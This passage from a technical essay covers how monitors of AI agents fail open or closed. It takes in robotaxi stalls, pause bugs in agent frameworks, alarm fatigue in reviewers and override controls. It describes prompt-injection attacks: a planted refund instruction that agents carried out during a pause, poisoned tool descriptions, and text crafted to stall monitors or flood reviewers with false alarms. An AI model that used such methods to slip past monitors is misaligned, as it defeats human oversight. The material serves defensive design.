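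Even a small share of long stops did real harm. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative first told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its account of a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that, in one case, emergency staff trying to reach the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

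Waiting for a person works only while staff can keep up with requests. Suppose ten staff each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. If the cars send 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The power cut was a common-cause failure, because it made many cars uncertain at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that stopped cars can also trap other stopped cars. Staff may then have to move them in a particular order.

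Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the company has also given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to prioritise urgent problems. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car.

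These changes address dark signals, but cars can stop for other reasons. In July 2026, Waymo's cars ran out of charge and again blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In Wuhan, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at about the same time on March 31, 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police for the number and reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some couldn't open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

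### Four meanings of "closed"

A system that fails closed can do at least four different things.

| What the system does | What it needs | What one false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one action | Other steps that still make sense without it | That step, and sometimes an inconsistent record |
| Pauses the run | Saved state, and someone who will answer | The time until the answer comes |
| Ends the run | Reversible steps, or a record that lets someone finish the job | All the unfinished work |
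| Moves to a safe state | A fallback action approved in advance | The task, plus any harm the fallback does |

Refusing a single action disrupts the agent least. Claude Code normally does this, but after repeated blocks it asks the user to take over approvals. A refusal causes problems when later steps depend on the refused action or earlier steps are incomplete without it. The purchasing company could avoid this by having the monitor judge the payment and its accounting entry together before either runs, so that a block stops both. This only works if the agent knows both steps in advance, which it often won't in a longer job.

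A pause preserves the work only if the software saves both the conversation and a record of which actions have already taken effect. Without that record, the agent may repeat them. Saved information can also go out of date. If a clerk answers after two days, a colleague may already have paid the invoice by hand, so the agent should check again before it continues. Waymo's cars paused at the intersections, with no time limit after which they would pull over to the kerb.

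Before ending a run, the system should be able to undo the agent's work or hand it over. Engineers can prepare a reversing step, such as cancelling an order, for many actions. An email can't be unsent, and a bank transfer is hard to recover, so it helps to schedule such actions last.

An agent has to take further action to reach a safe state, and the monitor may be unavailable at that point. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent may do without the monitor's verdict. The safe state need not be a complete stop. Railways, for example, let trains continue slowly after a signal fails. The fallback also needs resources. A taxi can't pull over with an empty battery, so it has to start pulling over while it still has enough charge.

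### Does a stop command stop the agent?

Pausing or ending a run works only if the agent's actions stop when the software reports that they have. *Stop Means Stop* tested this in six frameworks. Each test ran a tiny workflow, without an AI model, in which a tool wrote to a log when its action would have taken effect. The log showed whether that happened before or after the stop.

The most serious fault involves actions that run in parallel. Suppose one branch of the purchasing agent's work asks a clerk to approve a new supplier while another branch pays that supplier. In five frameworks, the pause held only the branch waiting for approval. The other branch would still pay, so the clerk could reject the supplier after the money had gone. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the payment would take effect before the software could receive an answer. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a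 person's feedback only after a tool has run.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during a pause | Earlier action repeats after a pause | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
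| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but it reports the timeout only afterwards |

The cancellation results depend on how the tool runs. In the five Python frameworks, the action still took effect when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Three of them cancelled another kind of tool cleanly. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool that it can't stop, so the developer at least learns of the problem.

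To see how often the parallel fault might matter, the study gave live models three tasks that tend to produce parallel plans and ran the plans through LangGraph. Actions ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. This happened every time a model proposed the parallel plan, so the rates differ only because some models proposed it more often than others.

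Those tasks were chosen to provoke the fault, and ordinary work may rarely do so. The test plans paired a sensitive action with a harmless lookup, but in a separate benchmark of shop and airline tasks, none of the 71 sets of actions that included a sensitive action had that pairing. The study also collected 13 public reports of related faults, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was still deciding.

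An attacker can make the fault more likely. In another test, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none. All 121 refunds went through during the pause. An operator who paused the agent to review a suspicious ticket would have seen these refunds only after they were issued.

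The proposed fix, SoundGate, is a separate program outside the framework. Each tool must get permission from it immediately before acting. SoundGate holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, permanently blocks rejected actions, and blocks duplicates of actions it has already released. It also blocks every action from a cancelled run. With SoundGate, no action escaped in the same 1,200 runs, and the check added about a millisecond to each action in a benchmark.

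This works only if every tool checks with SoundGate before acting. If a developer forgets to connect one, the agent can act through it unchecked. In the study, the operating system closes most of this gap by blocking a tool's network access to everything except SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time it runs. Files and memory shared with other programs need separate restrictions.

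SoundGate fails closed, so an attacker who could crash it would stop the agent. SoundGate handled 180,000 malformed messages without crashing or releasing an action. An action can also wait forever if its approver never answers, so the study suggests a timer that rejects the action after a deadline.

A reliable stop can also leave a job half finished. If someone cancels the run after the purchasing agent has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, SoundGate will reject the accounting entry because it comes from a cancelled run. The operator then needs a separate run, or a person, to record the payment.

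### Emergency actions for robots

*AuthGuard-R* combines refusal with a fallback. Before a robot starts, its operator signs a description of the mission, including the objects, places and actions it may involve. The program refuses any ordinary action outside that description, and any action it can't check because of an error. A separate policy may authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help.

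In early tests, AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that two language models proposed in response to 240 attempts to change a robot's mission. In a separate set of hand-written cases, it rejected eleven unauthorised actions and accepted seven harmless ones. These tests didn't use a real robot, and the paper reports no test of the emergency set.

An accident during testing shows why each emergency action needs strict conditions. A robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed mission omitted that condition, so AuthGuard-R allowed an unwanted return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition. Without the condition, an attacker could keep sending the robot home, which would disrupt the mission as effectively as making the monitor block every action.

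The right emergency action also depends on what the robot is doing. An arm pressing against a person should release its force, but an arm holding a heavy load above someone shouldn't let go. A Cruise car had a similar problem in October 2023, when it struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The car stopped, misjudged the collision, and then tried to pull over to make the situation safer, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise later changed the software so that its cars would stay put after such a collision.

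### Training a monitor to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor together with a policy for steering the agent away from harm. Their system, ReGuard, allows the agent's action if it predicts that the agent can still avoid harm afterwards. Otherwise, it replaces the action with one from that policy.

The method starts with a safety margin *ℓ*, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle. The margin is negative once the car has hit something. For each situation, the monitor estimates

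*V* = max over policies (min over time *ℓ*).

For each way of driving, the minimum is the closest the car will come to a crash. The maximum selects the way of driving that keeps the car furthest from a crash at that closest point. If *V* is negative, the car can't avoid a crash. A car that is 20 metres from a wall but needs 25 metres to stop or turn away already has a negative *V*. A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a crash would detect the danger too late.

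In a simulation, a language model steered a car past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead. With ReGuard choosing every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of trips and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, set to do minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%. The best result, 85.2%, came from a controller with perfect information about the car's position.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with plain blocking. They trained a version of Llama Guard to detect actions that would cause an immediate crash, and ended the simulation whenever it detected one. This produced the fewest crashes, but only because ending the simulation removed the car from the road just before impact. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without a monitor, while ReGuard produced the most successful trips with every language model they tested.

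Adding a recovery policy to the blocking monitor hardly helped, even though one such policy had succeeded in 81.9% of trips when it drove the whole way. By the time the monitor detected the danger, the car had no room left to recover. Like an automatic plant shutdown, a monitor's fallback has to start early enough to work.

ReGuard still tended to overestimate how well it could recover, flagging only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed to keep the car safe. Training it also requires a simulator that can show which actions lead to harm, and many office tasks don't have one.

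The evidence from a shopping task is thinner. An agent had to get a cart's total below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Blocking the agent's changes would have left the cart over budget. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training.

None of these experiments included an attacker who triggered the monitor on purpose. An attacker who triggered ReGuard would make it take over from the agent, so the operator would need to know how much harm ReGuard's replacement actions could do.

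### The EU's rule on stopping

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires developers to make these systems robust. Redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", is an optional way to do this.

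High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the purchasing agent would probably fall outside these rules. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so developers have to work out what it means for each system. It's doubtful that a pause button would comply if it lets a parallel action through, or if it reliably stops a database migration between two batches but the developer has provided no way to finish or reverse the migration.

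## Who may override a monitor that blocks too often?

After a monitor stops an agent, someone has to decide when the agent may continue. If most stops are false alarms, that person may begin approving actions without reading them, or switch the monitor off. A system that fails closed can slowly come to fail open this way, and an attacker can speed it up. The thief in the earlier example gained nothing from stalling a monitor that fails closed, but could gain a lot from causing false alarms that wear out the clerk who reviews blocked payments.

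### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

Researchers call this alarm fatigue. They have studied it mostly in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care called for any action, and only 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers timed how quickly nurses responded to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. These are the estimates from their statistical model:

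| Alarms from the same patient in the past two hours that needed no action | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill their patients were. A nurse with a very sick patient may hear more alarms and also have less time to answer them.

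A larger study by the same group makes the effect of recent alarms less certain. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, it covered 38 nurses and 100 patients over 551 hours, and its model accounted for several factors. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to false alarms may matter more than recent exposure. The nurses could evidently still pick out the urgent alarms, but a clerk reviewing an agent's actions can do that only if the monitor's alerts describe the suspected problem.

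Doctors also see on-screen reminders, such as a note that a patient is due a vaccine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one, so three more would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

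The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The number of alerts and repeats therefore seems to matter more than workload or lost novelty. A false-alarm attack on an agent would probably produce many repeats too, because blocked agents often retry. The records don't show how many of the ignored reminders were worth following.

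The review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* reports that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms, although silencing a false alarm can be the right response. Another review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, found cases in which staff deliberately disabled alarms because they were exhausted by earlier experience.

Instructions help only a little. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms, for example by delaying or by silencing the alarm without looking for the cause. After the nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53.1%.

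### Approving an agent's actions without reading them

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve most commands, because most are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

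*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and links 80 of them to automatic approval. It attributes 31, which may overlap with the 80, to prompts that gave users too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, since people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

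To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

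Anthropic sells the monitor that did so well in this study. The testers' own files weren't at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own work. Nobody was trying to cause false alarms in the test that produced the 89% figure, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who was, or how the people who rely on it would respond. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

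People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones. The descriptions were in plain language, and participants had good reason to stay alert because the session was short and more than a third of the actions were unauthorised. In real use, a reviewer may go days without seeing a harmful action.

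For another group in Yan's study, a model approved routine actions and sent the rest to the participants. It sent them all seven unauthorised actions, which they approved 46% of the time. Some of the approved actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but participants also let the agent read private messages and permanently delete a work timesheet.

Developers who are careful in other ways still seem to approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The respondents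 were volunteers describing their own habits. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

### Can a person decide when the monitor can't?

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 of an agent's actions a day, all harmless, and a clerk reviews every action it blocks. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work, the clerk reviews 4 actions a day. If an attacker plants text that makes the monitor block half of the actions, the clerk reviews 500. At one minute each, the daily work grows from four minutes to more than eight hours.

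Monitors can reach such rates even without an attacker. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the monitors in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files without being told whose, the monitors wrongly blocked between 10% and 37% of authorised actions. At those rates, the clerk would receive 100 to 370 wrongly blocked actions a day.

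The researchers also replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with a more capable one. The new model refused all 197 requests for a detailed review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In one set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, which is 60% of the set.

Suppose the agent also proposes paying one false invoice, and the monitor correctly blocks it. On a normal day, the invoice is one of 5 actions waiting for the clerk, but during the attack it is one of 501. If the clerk did as well as Anthropic's testers, the chance of stopping the payment would fall from about 17% to 5%. The clerk might do better, because the monitor has flagged every action in the queue, whereas the testers saw ordinary prompts. But after hundreds of false alarms, the clerk would have little reason to trust a flag.

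Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then became steadily less reliable. When the monitor sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows how such an attack could work but not how likely it is to succeed.

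A system that sends actions to a person can therefore still fail open or closed. It fails closed if the clerk never gets to an action, because the agent keeps waiting, and it fails open if the clerk approves everything without checking. The company could limit the queue to what one person can read carefully, perhaps 40 actions a day, and hold the rest until someone finds out why the number of actions has jumped. A saboteur could then delay the agent's work, but a thief couldn't use the backlog to get a payment through.

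### What a disciplined override would contain

Process plants require a permit to bypass an automatic safety shutdown, and an agent's operator could use similar rules. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the monitor starts blocking all of them. Because the clerk wants to clear the backlog, the finance manager decides whether to override the monitor. The manager allows payments to that supplier's existing bank account until 6 p.m., up to €5,000 each and €20,000 in total. The system records the manager's name and reason, and keeps blocking payments to any new account. Before the override ends, someone adjusts the monitor and tests it on a real invoice and a fake one.

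A manager who can override the monitor should assume that an attacker may have caused the false alarms to get an override. If the manager switches the monitor off for the afternoon, a thief who planted the text that triggered it could redirect a payment to a new account. A limited override that keeps payments to new accounts blocked would prevent this.

Claude Code has some of these controls, according to documentation from Anthropic:

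| Part of the override | What an agent's operator needs | What Claude Code offers |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | Someone who isn't under pressure to finish the task | Users can start a session in bypass mode themselves, unless an administrator has disabled it |
| Narrow scope | One action, or one type of action on named targets | Users can retry one blocked action or allow a particular command, but bypass mode lifts nearly every check |
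| Expiry | An end time chosen in advance | Bypass mode can last for one session, or apply to every new session if the user makes it the default |
| Substitute limits | A spending cap, a sandbox or another working check | Rules that forbid an action still apply, and Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in an isolated container or virtual machine |
| Record | Who approved the override, why, and until when | The user accepts responsibility once, and the software saves that acceptance |

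Claude Code is better at keeping outsiders and the agent itself from switching off the checks. An outsider who can edit a project can't turn on bypass mode through a settings file inside it. In auto mode, the monitor also blocks the agent by default from launching another agent whose checks are disabled. Users can switch to bypass mode mid-session only if they enabled it at the start, which makes it harder to use on impulse after a frustrating block.

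The controls are weaker when the user wants the override, because the same person can request and approve it. Others may also not notice it. Someone following a local session from a phone won't see that it is in bypass mode, because the session doesn't report that mode to Anthropic's app. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many teams would have trouble finding out afterwards what an agent did without its checks.

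Users may now have less reason to bypass the checks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283, so users see fewer prompts.

An override also needs firm limits. In Yan's study, a third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system asked them about unauthorised actions, they approved two-thirds. This group blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either other group, although Yan added some participants to it after the initial random assignment. At the purchasing company, a rule never to pay new bank accounts during an override would give more protection than a rule to ask the clerk about them.

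Software shouldn't turn repeated approvals into permanent permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired. A "don't ask again" button that appears after the fiftieth prompt and never expires makes that mistake.

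An operator can sometimes avoid an override by telling the monitor more clearly what the agent may do. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating which targets the agent could change, false blocks fell from 42% to 2% in Claude Code, from 10% to 3% in Codex and from 29% to 2% in Qwen Code. The monitors also missed far fewer unauthorised actions, whereas switching a monitor off gives up all its protection. The researchers based these sentences on the benchmark's correct answers, so a user who forgets an important limit would see less improvement.

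### When switching a check off is reasonable

A monitor can cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent tests software in a disposable container that has no internet access and holds no private data. The monitor checks 200 actions a day and wrongly blocks 10% of them. At €2 per false alarm, that costs €40 a day. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each would require rebuilding the container for €20, a monitor that catches 83% of them saves about €3 a day. Switching it off would save the operator about €37 a day, and the container would still limit the damage.

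If each harmful action were a €5,000 payment instead, the same monitor would save €830 a day and be well worth its €40 cost. Removing a useless check can also make people safer elsewhere, because it leaves them more attention for the alarms that matter. Anthropic's advice to use bypass mode only in isolated environments follows similar reasoning, although the software doesn't require isolation on an ordinary user account.

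An attacker can trigger false alarms until the monitor seems more trouble than it is worth. Before switching it off, the operator should find out where the alarms come from. If most of them involve one supplier's documents, the company can stop the agent from reading those and keep the monitor on for other documents.

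## Can a monitor avoid one default for every action?

An operator can let an agent read pages without a verdict from the monitor and still require one for payments. Other measures make false alarms and missing verdicts rarer, or limit the harm they cause. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but hardly ever against someone trying to trigger the monitor, so the case for them depends heavily on reasoning rather than test results.

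### Setting the default by what the action can do

Weighing the harm of blocking an action against the harm of allowing it requires the probability that the action is bad, which a stalled monitor can't supply. The software can still determine what the action would do, and often whether anyone could undo it.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a controller that uses this information. It gives each tool a fixed severity, based on facts such as whether the tool moves money, and adjusts it for the size of the action. It also sorts actions by how easily someone could reverse them. It then picks the response with the lowest total cost:

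*γpc* + the cost of the response

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the harm if it is, and *γ* is the share of errors that gets past the response. The researchers set *γ* at 1 for running the action directly, 0.42 for checking it first, 0.15 for trying it in a sandbox and 0.04 for asking a person. With these settings, the controller can respond differently to three actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. It runs a harmless search directly (*c* = 0.05), tries a reversible edit in a sandbox (*c* = 0.4), and asks a person about an irreversible transfer (*c* = 0.9).

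In simulated tasks of 20 actions each, 7.0% of tasks included a seriously harmful error when the main controller matched its response to how reversible each action was. The figure was 15.5% when that controller could only check actions, and so could not vary its response in this way. It was 14.8% for a controller that ranked actions only by their chance of being wrong.

Another controller in the simulation ranked actions by potential harm alone, which is roughly the information left when a monitor gives no verdict. Without the probability, it sent more actions to a person (13.8%, compared with 8.7% for the main controller), but it had the fewest tasks with serious errors, at 4.4%.

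The simulation had no attacker, and the researchers assumed how well each response works. The results also depend on good estimates of harm. When the controller underestimated harm by half, serious errors affected 18.8% of tasks. A company that classed "change a supplier's bank account" as a minor edit would lose much of the protection.

Setting defaults this way mainly defends against the stall attack, because stalling the monitor no longer gets a payment through and planted text can't change a tool's fixed severity. But false alarms can still delay payments, and a thief may look for a series of minor actions that together do serious harm.

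### Falling back on fixed rules

If a reasoning monitor times out, the software can instead apply fixed rules, which planted text can't slow down. *LEANGUARD* gives an idea of the benefits and drawbacks of such rules, although its developers tested them as the main monitor, not as a fallback.

LeanGuard allows a call only if a rule permits it, the call meets every requirement and no prohibition applies. In one test, 17 rules covered the 16 tools of a shop's customer service agent. They required, for example, that the customer owned the order and had confirmed the change. LeanGuard took these facts from the shop's database and a record of earlier events, so a note on a web page claiming that the customer had agreed would not count as confirmation.

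On τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, agents carried out at least 33 calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9% with it when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

The rules were far more disruptive on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. They cut the success rate of planted instructions from 22.3% to 3.8%, but the agents had permission only to read, so their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Medical tasks accounted for part of that drop because the rules blocked patient registration. In the other six fields, success fell from 60.2% to 24.3%, and 76.2% of the harmless runs examined contained at least one call that the rules would stop. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their success rate stayed almost the same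 (75.1% and 75.3%).

If these rules were a fallback, a saboteur who stalled the main monitor could reduce the agent to roughly that level of service. That is better than a complete stop, but most of the damage would remain unless the rules also permitted common changes, such as the purchasing company's payments to known suppliers.

A fallback does little about false alarms, because the main monitor has already returned "block". If the rules could overturn that verdict, the weaker check would override the stronger one. An attacker can also look for harmful actions that the rules permit, or for harm that involves no tool call. In customer service and travel tasks where the harm was only in the agent's reply, attacks still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

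*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) applies rules first and sends only ambiguous actions to a model, which leaves an attacker fewer checks to stall. If the model is unavailable, the system returns "review", which holds the action for a person or a second policy. By default, an action that matches no rule and no risk pattern runs, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need to stall anything. Operators can change this default. The system gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios, but "review" was never the right verdict, so the test doesn't show what happens when held actions pile up.

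### Keeping planted text away from the monitor

In Claude Code, Anthropic removes tool results from the monitor's input, which protects against both attacks as long as the planted text stays in those results. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains instructions for the agent to send secret settings to an outside address. The monitor's input leaves out the file but includes the agent's attempt to send the secrets, which the user never asked for.

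Withholding too much from a monitor can also cause false alarms. Anthropic tried a version that read only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A separate probe reads tool results before the agent sees them. If a result looks like it contains planted instructions, the probe adds a warning and passes the result on, so a false alarm from the probe doesn't stop the agent.

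The purchasing company's monitor also couldn't compare an invoice with the order. The company could fix this by sending the monitor selected facts from its own records, such as the supplier's approved account, the amount of the open order and the delivery date. Each field should accept only a number, a date or an entry from a list, because a free-text field such as "payment reference" would allow planted text to reach the monitor again.

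An attacker could still try to get the agent to copy text into a tool call. They could also send a false invoice with a plausible amount and date. There seems to be no published test of attempts to stall or trigger a monitor with this restricted view.

### Isolating the source of the trouble

When a document sets off or stalls the monitor, the software could remove it and let the agent continue. The closest experiment, in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), involves poisoned tool descriptions. An attacker changes the text that tells an agent what one tool does, so that the agent also calls another tool, for example to transfer money.

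The proposed defence, Tool-Guard, checks each call before it runs. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the called tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again, once with each list. A poisoned description on one list then can't influence the use of tools on the other, even if Tool-Guard hasn't identified which description the attacker changed.

With GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 58.8% of their tasks with Tool-Guard and 26.8% with the checks alone. The attack succeeded 2.1% of the time in both cases, so Tool-Guard raised the completion rate with no measurable loss of security. Hiding the suspect tools completely gave a completion rate of 41.2%. In a timing test with GPT-4o mini, tasks took about 3.7 times as long as with no defence. The attackers in these tests wanted a harmful action to run and weren't trying to cause false alarms.

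Isolating a document is harder because the agent may already have acted on it, so the software would have to return the agent to its state before it read the document. The software would also have to find the right document. If one of eight documents is stalling the monitor, the software can repeat the check with half of them, see whether the monitor stalls again, and keep halving the group that contains the document. This takes three checks, or at most 30 seconds if each check has a ten-second limit.

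This could help against both attacks when the agent doesn't need the document. If the document is the invoice, the payment has to wait. A saboteur could respond by planting text in many documents. A thief might want a document removed, such as an email warning that a supplier's bank details are false. So passing a second check without the document shouldn't be enough to release a payment.

### Separate time budgets

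In the test by Zhou and colleagues, one poisoned agent made the others wait about two minutes for their shared monitor. Giving each agent a separate budget of checking time would prevent this. For example, if five agents share a monitor that can do 60 seconds of checking per minute, each could get 12 seconds. A stalled agent would then use up only its own share. The company could also isolate any page that has used more than, say, 20 seconds in total. The stalled agent would still get no verdict, and some of the monitor's capacity would sit idle on quiet days.

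A limit on input length also protects other users of the monitor. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that rejects overlong inputs, which make up 2.1% of its traffic, before they use any processor time. But if an agent reads outside material, the limit gives a saboteur another way to block harmless work, by making the input too long.

A budget can also cause errors when it runs out. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tried a risk budget, which limited how much risk the agent could take in one task without extra checks. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with serious errors rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because once the budget ran out, minor actions late in the task went through checks they didn't need. By analogy, a company with a time budget should reserve some of it for payments, so that checks on web pages can't use it all.

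### Several monitors that vote

A company could run three monitors and block an action only if at least two flag it. But if the monitors almost always raise false alarms together, this setup wrongly blocks actions about as often as a single monitor would. That may happen when all three read the same poisoned page.

Even with independent monitors, voting helps only against weak attacks. If planted text sets off each monitor with probability *q*, it sets off at least two of the three with probability

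3*q*² − 2*q*³.

When *q* is 20%, voting reduces the attacker's chance to about 10%. At 50% it makes no difference, and at 80% it raises the chance to about 90%. The same calculation applies to stalls if the software needs verdicts from two monitors.

No published experiment seems to have tested voting monitors against an attacker. Zhou and colleagues' stall text transferred between unrelated models, which suggests that a high share of stalls would have a common cause. That share may be lower for false alarms, because the strings that cause them transferred less well.

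Giving the monitors different inputs would probably help more than using different models. One monitor could apply fixed rules to the company's records while the other two read documents. But under two-out-of-three voting, an attacker who fooled both document readers would outvote the rule-based monitor, so that monitor should be able to block payments to new accounts on its own.

### Authenticated stop commands

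An attacker can also plant text that looks like an order to stop. An agent that obeys "cease all purchasing" in an email has the same weakness as the Polish trains that braked for any radio-stop signal. The company's software should accept a stop command only if it has a valid signature, and the agent should treat the same words in a document as ordinary text.

Existing designs for agents authenticate permissions, but the same methods would work for stop commands. When a robot's signed mission expires, *AuthGuard-R* can ask the operator for a new one. LeanGuard ties a customer's confirmation to one exact action and accepts it only once. A signed stop command should likewise name the agents it covers, and should expire so that an attacker can't record it and send it again later.

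Signatures prevent forged stops but don't help with false alarms or stalls. If planted text leads the monitor to order a stop, that order carries a valid signature. The company can limit the damage by letting the monitor hold a single action or pause a single agent, and letting only named people stop the whole fleet. Commands to resume work need a signature too, because a thief could otherwise restart an agent that staff had paused.

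The company could keep a stop button for each agent that works without a signature, in case a key has expired. If the button is reachable only from the company's internal network, only someone already inside could send a forged command, and each command would halt only one agent.

### Holding, retrying and continuing within limits

Many actions can wait. A monitor can hold an invoice due in two weeks until tomorrow without making the payment late, and by then someone may have removed the planted text. But a saboteur can leave the text in place until the deadline, so a person must decide on each held action by a set time. Urgent orders and the network defence agent's work can't wait that long.

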